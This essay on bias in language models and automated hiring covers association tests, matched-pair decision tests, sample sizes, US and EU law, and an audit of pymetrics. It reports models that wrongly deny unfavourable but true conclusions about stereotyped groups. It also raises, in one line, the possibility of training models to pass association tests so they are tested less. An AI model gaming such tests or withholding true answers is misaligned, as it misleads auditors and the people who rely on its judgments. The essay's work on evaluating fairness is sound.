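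The research on step-by-step reasoning fits this explanation. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning lowered the association scores of some models. Among the 15 stereotypes they compared, scores fell most for the one linking race and guilt and hardly changed for those about skin tone and body weight. They point out that words like "dark" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people. Perhaps reasoning helps only when the model identifies the task as one about social groups. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may either steer the answer from the start or suppress a stereotyped answer the model would otherwise give. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which happens. The drop could also disappear if an employer turned reasoning off to save money.

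### When the correction overrides the evidence

A model tuned to hold back unfavourable conclusions about certain groups may hold them back even when they are true. *The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,032 pairs of short stories. In one pair, a family is considering two babysitters, a transgender woman and a man. One of them has been a bad influence on the children, and the parents don't trust that person. The model is asked whether that babysitter is untrustworthy with kids, and the story supports "yes" in either case. GPT-5.5 answered yes about the man but no about the transgender woman, and added a warning about generalising from gender identity.

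The researchers calculated:

misfire rate = pairs where the model is right about the man but wrong about the transgender woman / pairs where it is right about the man

with the equivalent groups in other stories. Across 25 models the rate ran from 4.7% to 18.9%. The people who took the test never made this error.

Some of these errors are ordinary mistakes. A careless model would be wrong about only the transgender woman about as often as it was wrong about only the man. Deng and colleagues also report the rate of this opposite error, and the difference between the two rates is better evidence of suppression than the misfire rate alone. GPT-5.4 misfired in 17.6% of cases and made the opposite error in 6.4%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.7 were 10.7% and 3.6%. Misfires were significantly more common in seven models, including several of the most advanced, but the opposite error was significantly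 more common in six others.

Deng and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations of three open models. They used failures from a version of the test that put a warning such as "It is not okay to assume..." before the story about the stereotyped group. In half or more of the failures in each model, the middle layers favoured "yes" and the last layer produced "no". Switching off ten attention heads, the components that move information between words, restored the right answer in 83% of failures for Llama 3.1 8B and 80% for Mistral 7B, but only 17% for Gemma 3 27B. This shows that those heads were suppressing the right answer in Llama and Mistral.

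This resembles the half-point correction in the earlier example, except that it cancels evidence instead of a stereotype. It is less certain that tuning caused it. After tuning, the misfire rate rose from 1.3% to 6.2% in Llama and from 4.6% to 6.3% in Gemma, but it fell in Mistral, whose untuned version could barely do the task.

The results on disability show that tuning can have uneven effects. GPT-5.4 misfired on 49% of the disability pairs, and Qwen2.5 72B on 39%. Yet the tuned models in the hiring study, which included Qwen2.5 72B, selected disabled candidates less often on average. Models may have learned not to say bad things about disabled people without learning to hire them. Wang, Shen and Thaler found a possible reason in Olmo's safety training data, where conversations arguing for equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race.

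Research by Tristan Botelho of the Yale School of Management may describe a milder form of the same caution. In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out*, GPT evaluated startup pitches that were identical except for the founder's name. Across 26,000 evaluations, it did not systematically give founders from underrepresented minorities lower scores. It avoided ranking them last but did not make them any more likely to win, so an investor who funds only the top pitch would see no difference. The Russian technology site iXBT reported that the bias persists in the model's internal weights, but changing names and comparing rankings can't establish that. Doing so would require intervening on the model's activity.

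### If training creates the link

These studies suggest that the link between an association and a decision depends partly on training. Developers can strengthen, weaken or reverse that link when they retrain a model, probably without measuring it.

This supports the moderate form of the outcome view. If tuning can change decisions without changing associations, a developer has to test the decisions again after each round of training and check for gaps in both directions. An employer whose system picks the woman in 53% of contests between equally qualified men and women is treating applicants differently because of their sex, even though the gap is the opposite of the usual stereotype.

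On the representational view, equal or even favourable decisions give little reassurance about the text a model writes. The tuned Llama produced more stereotyped pairings than the untuned one, and a parent who asks about the babysitter gets a false answer. A developer who trains a model to avoid demeaning text would need to check that it can still report unwelcome facts about individuals.

A link that Bai and colleagues measured in GPT-4 may be absent or reversed in a model with different tuning, so a developer can't assume that a high association score predicts a penalty in the model's decisions. This removes one argument for the predictor view, but another applies if decisions are equal only because a correction offsets the association. The association could then affect decisions whenever a prompt fails to trigger the correction, and an ambiguous word or an unfamiliar layout might be enough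 to cause that.

Researchers could test this by blocking the correction in models with strong associations and equal decisions, then checking whether a gap appears in the direction of the association. If it does, the association was a real risk that the matched-pair test missed. If the decisions stay equal, the model probably wasn't using the association to make them. Sun and colleagues intervened on word pairings, and Nguyen and Tan on decisions that were already unequal, so neither study answers the question for a model that treats Julia and Ben alike.

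## What a fairness claim should rest on

An employer that buys a hiring system usually can't look inside the model for a correction that might fail, so it has to judge the developer's claims from tests and records of use. Some of those claims need far more evidence than others.

### What each claim needs

"The model holds no stereotypes" is a claim about associations, and probably nobody can support it for a current chat model. A developer would have to measure every group and trait in every language, using tests that often give conflicting results. The developer could make a more modest claim by reporting the test and the result, for example that the average score on 21 word-pairing tests was between −0.05 and 0.05. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show how the model ranks applicants.

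A matched-pair test can support a claim about a model's decisions, such as "the model treated matched applicants alike in this test." The tester should compare the answers within each pair and use an equivalence test. The claim should also name the model version, the prompt and the order of the candidates, since changing any of these can change the result.

A model can treat groups equally and still make bad decisions. Abdullah X compared each model's scores with the scores the candidates should have received on the evidence. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the equivalence test for elite and common surnames and ranked the candidates nearly correctly, but its scores were off by about 58 points on average. An employer with a fixed pass mark could have got equally useless decisions for both groups.

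The claim "this deployed system is fair" is the hardest to support, because it covers the prompt, any summaries the model works from, and the people who act on its recommendations. It needs records of real decisions, broken down by group and by job. It also needs a definition of "fair", because a system can ignore applicants' names and still reject far more women than men. The developer of a general-purpose model can't make this claim for its customers, because it doesn't control how they use the model.

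### What American law examines

The two theories of discrimination in American employment law, disparate treatment and disparate impact, both concern what happens to workers and applicants. Neither makes an association unlawful in itself. The law may come closest to doing so in its treatment of stereotyped remarks. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), a partner at an accounting firm told Ann Hopkins that she could improve her chances of promotion by walking and dressing more femininely. Four Supreme Court justices wrote that such remarks can be evidence that sex played a part in a decision, but don't inevitably prove it.

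A court might similarly treat a model's word lists as evidence that still has to be connected to a decision. The lists would probably be weaker evidence than the remarks, which were about Hopkins herself and the promotion she wanted.

Federal policy on disparate impact changed in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to reassess pending cases that rely on disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that a group of former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC),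 which enforces Title VII, called this opinion "legally flawed".

The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures contain the 80% threshold, often called the four-fifths rule. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the parts of the guidelines that interpret the law. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that this would not end disparate-impact claims, because those claims rest on Title VII itself. Some states are strengthening their own rules. Illinois, for example, prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

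Employers also have a reason to keep measuring even if they expect no disparate-impact case. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) points out that a large disparity the employer can't explain may be evidence of intentional discrimination, now the EEOC's priority. But a second EEOC proposal would end the duty to keep the data needed to calculate selection rates by race, sex and ethnicity.

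### New York's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers who use automated tools to make hiring or promotion decisions, or to assist substantially with them. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

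If a tool selects 120 of 400 women (30%) and 200 of 500 men (40%), the ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so the employer could publish its 0.75 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other laws.

The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, so it would miss the disability penalty that Wang, Shen and Thaler found when language models chose between résumés. It also doesn't test associations. Compliance has been patchy, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) notes that employers have discretion over whether they consider themselves covered. The paper also criticises the city's guidance for an example that seems to merge data from different jobs,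 and even different employers, into one ratio.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems for selecting and evaluating job applicants as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers using the system must monitor how it works. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

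The Act comes closer than the American rules to giving associations some weight. Developers must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. If a system keeps learning while in use, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs influence its later decisions, as happened in the hiring game with invented groups. A word-pairing test might help a developer find such a bias, but the Act doesn't require one, and it covers only biases likely to affect people's treatment or rights.

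Wang, Shen and Thaler argue that both the AI Act and Local Law 144 focus on aggregate discrimination against protected groups. Their results raise a different concern, that models may help some disadvantaged groups while penalising another.

### What laboratories publish

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a system card that describes the model's safety tests. The 2025 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 include results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Its questions resemble the one about a man with a briefcase and a man in a wheelchair. In half of them, the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". In the other half, the text gives the answer, which may fit or contradict a stereotype.

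Abdullah X describes BBQ as a bridge between association and behaviour. BBQ mostly tests whether a model will state a stereotyped inference when it could decline. A model could score well by learning to answer "unknown" and still have strong associations, or make stereotyped decisions, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

A good BBQ result therefore doesn't support a claim that a model holds no stereotypes or that it is fair in hiring. Laboratories know how to test decisions, since the 70 yes-or-no decision questions on which Bai and colleagues found GPT-4 almost unbiased came from researchers at Anthropic. An employer would learn more from a system card that gave decision gaps for several kinds of decision, with margins of error.

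### How many cases a decision test needs

Decision tests can also give false reassurance, often because they are too small. Suppose a model recommends 50% of men and 45% of women with the same qualifications. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, a tester who gives the model separate sets of applications from men and women needs:

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55] / (0.50 − 0.45)² ≈ 1,560

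The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 100 cases per group, the chance of detecting the gap is about 11%, so a test that small would usually show "no significant difference" for a model that rejects five extra women in every hundred. Detecting a one-point gap (50% against 49%) with the same reliability requires about 39,000 cases per group.

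A matched-pair test is more efficient, because both copies of an application have the same qualifications. Suppose the model recommends only Ben in 10% of pairs and only Julia in 5%, and treats both alike in the rest. The gap is again five points, but about 470 pairs are enough. Each pair should come from a different application, since running one application 470 times would show only how the model treats that applicant.

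We can also test for individual failures. Suppose we take 100 prompts at random from real use, swap the name in each, and find that the recommendation never changes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so a failure rate of nearly 3% is still compatible with a perfect result. At that rate, a system that handles 10,000 applications a year would make about 300 recommendations that depend on the name.

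The 3% limit applies only to the kind of use we sampled. If five of the 100 prompts concerned tenants, the failure rate for tenant screening could still be as high as 45%. And if the developer wrote the 100 prompts itself, the result sets no limit on the failure rate in customers' prompts. (Some models also give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester should run some prompts twice without changing the name, to see how often the recommendation changes anyway.)

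### Four million applications

Even a large set of real decisions can look fair or unfair depending on how someone adds it up. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million job applications that 3.4 million people made between 2018 and 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, it trained a program to distinguish the employer's chosen staff from other players, and the program then recommended some applicants and not others. These programs aren't language models, so nobody could give them a word-pairing test.

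Across all jobs, the tool recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people. The impact ratio was 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, above 0.8. Asian and Hispanic applicants also had ratios above 0.8.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. For example, if 40 of 100 Black applicants and 55 of 100 white applicants are recommended for a position, the ratio is 0.73 and the difference is significant. With only 50 applicants in each group and the same recommendation rates, the ratio would still be 0.73, but chance could easily explain the difference.

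They found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of the positions they could test and against Asian applicants at 5.3%. The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received about 26% of all applications from Black people. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most favoured group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have gone forward, or 29 in every 100.

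The overall figures hid this for two reasons. Opposite gaps in different positions can cancel out, as Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains. A gap in one position can also disappear in the overall figures even when no other position has an opposite gap. Suppose ten positions each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and the tool recommends 60% of both groups except at one position, where it recommends only 30% of Black applicants. Overall, it recommends 57% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.95, but the ratio at that one position is 0.5.

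Examining hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. Before correcting for this, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants at 17.6% of positions and against Hispanic applicants at 6.1%. The correction, which aims to keep false findings to about 5% of those reported, reduced the figure for Hispanic applicants to 0.8%. An auditor who checks every position without a correction could therefore report bias that isn't there.

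The results don't show that the tool broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell how well qualified the applicants were, whether the games predicted success at work, or whether a less discriminatory tool would have served employers as well. About 60% of applicants didn't report a race. The researchers think the missing data makes their figures too low, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported one.

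The tool scored people on how they played the games, not on their names. Changing only the name would have left the score the same, so the tool would have passed a matched-pair test at every position. Pymetrics also tried to remove adverse impact from each program before employers used it. Neither measure was enough to ensure even results among the people who actually applied.

An employer cannot detect some kinds of unfairness from its own records alone. Of the people who applied for ten positions through the vendor pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. When other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, the rejections were roughly independent of one another. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that sharing a vendor links employers' decisions. If many employers used the same language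 model, it might mark down the same applicant at all of them, even though each employer's own records looked fair.

### Using associations to choose what to test

Bai and colleagues propose using association scores to choose which decisions to test. The main advantage is that the scores take less work to produce. A developer can write a short word-pairing prompt for a new group or trait in minutes, whereas a realistic decision test needs hundreds of plausible applications.

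But even a small screening test leaves fewer answers for decision tests. Suppose a developer can collect 100,000 answers and has 500 possible uses, 20% of which have a five-point gap. A decision test with separate groups takes about 3,120 answers, so the developer could test 32 uses chosen at random. If it first collected 50 answers on associations for each use, it would have 75,000 left, enough for 24 decision tests. The table uses the weaker and stronger association tests from the earlier invented example, in which 25% and 50% of flagged uses, respectively, had a gap.

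| How the developer chooses | Uses tested | Uses tested that have a gap | Gaps detected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 32 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Flagged by the weaker association test | 24 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Flagged by the stronger association test | 24 | 12.0 | 9.6 |

The weaker test does slightly worse than choosing at random. Since screening takes a quarter of the budget, a flagged use must be at least a third more likely than average to have a gap (about 27% instead of 20%) for screening to match random choice. That threshold would be lower if screening took less of the budget. Nobody has measured how much more likely a real flag makes a gap, so we don't know which row is closest to the truth.

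The main objection is that associations may lead a tester to look for gaps in the wrong places, as they did for the medical stereotypes about wealth and religion, or to expect a gap in the wrong direction. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared their models with past experiments on human employers, who gave equally qualified Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than white applicants. The tuned models slightly favoured Black applicants instead, and a test designed only to detect a penalty would have missed this.

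If developers know that a low score means less testing, they could train a model to divide word lists evenly. Its decisions might stay the same but be tested less.

As well as looking at associations, a developer could choose which decisions to test first by how many people they affect, how much damage they do when they go wrong, or how little evidence the model has to work from. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that when a résumé had no work experience, models penalised women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more heavily than they otherwise would. A developer might therefore test a model used for hiring school leavers before one used for hiring experienced surgeons, whatever the association scores are.

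A developer could sensibly spend most of its testing budget on high-stakes decisions and those based on thin evidence, and some on decisions with strong, closely matched associations. It should choose the rest at random, including uses with low association scores. If the uses flagged for their associations have more gaps than the random ones, the developer can give associations more weight next time; otherwise it can stop paying for the screening.
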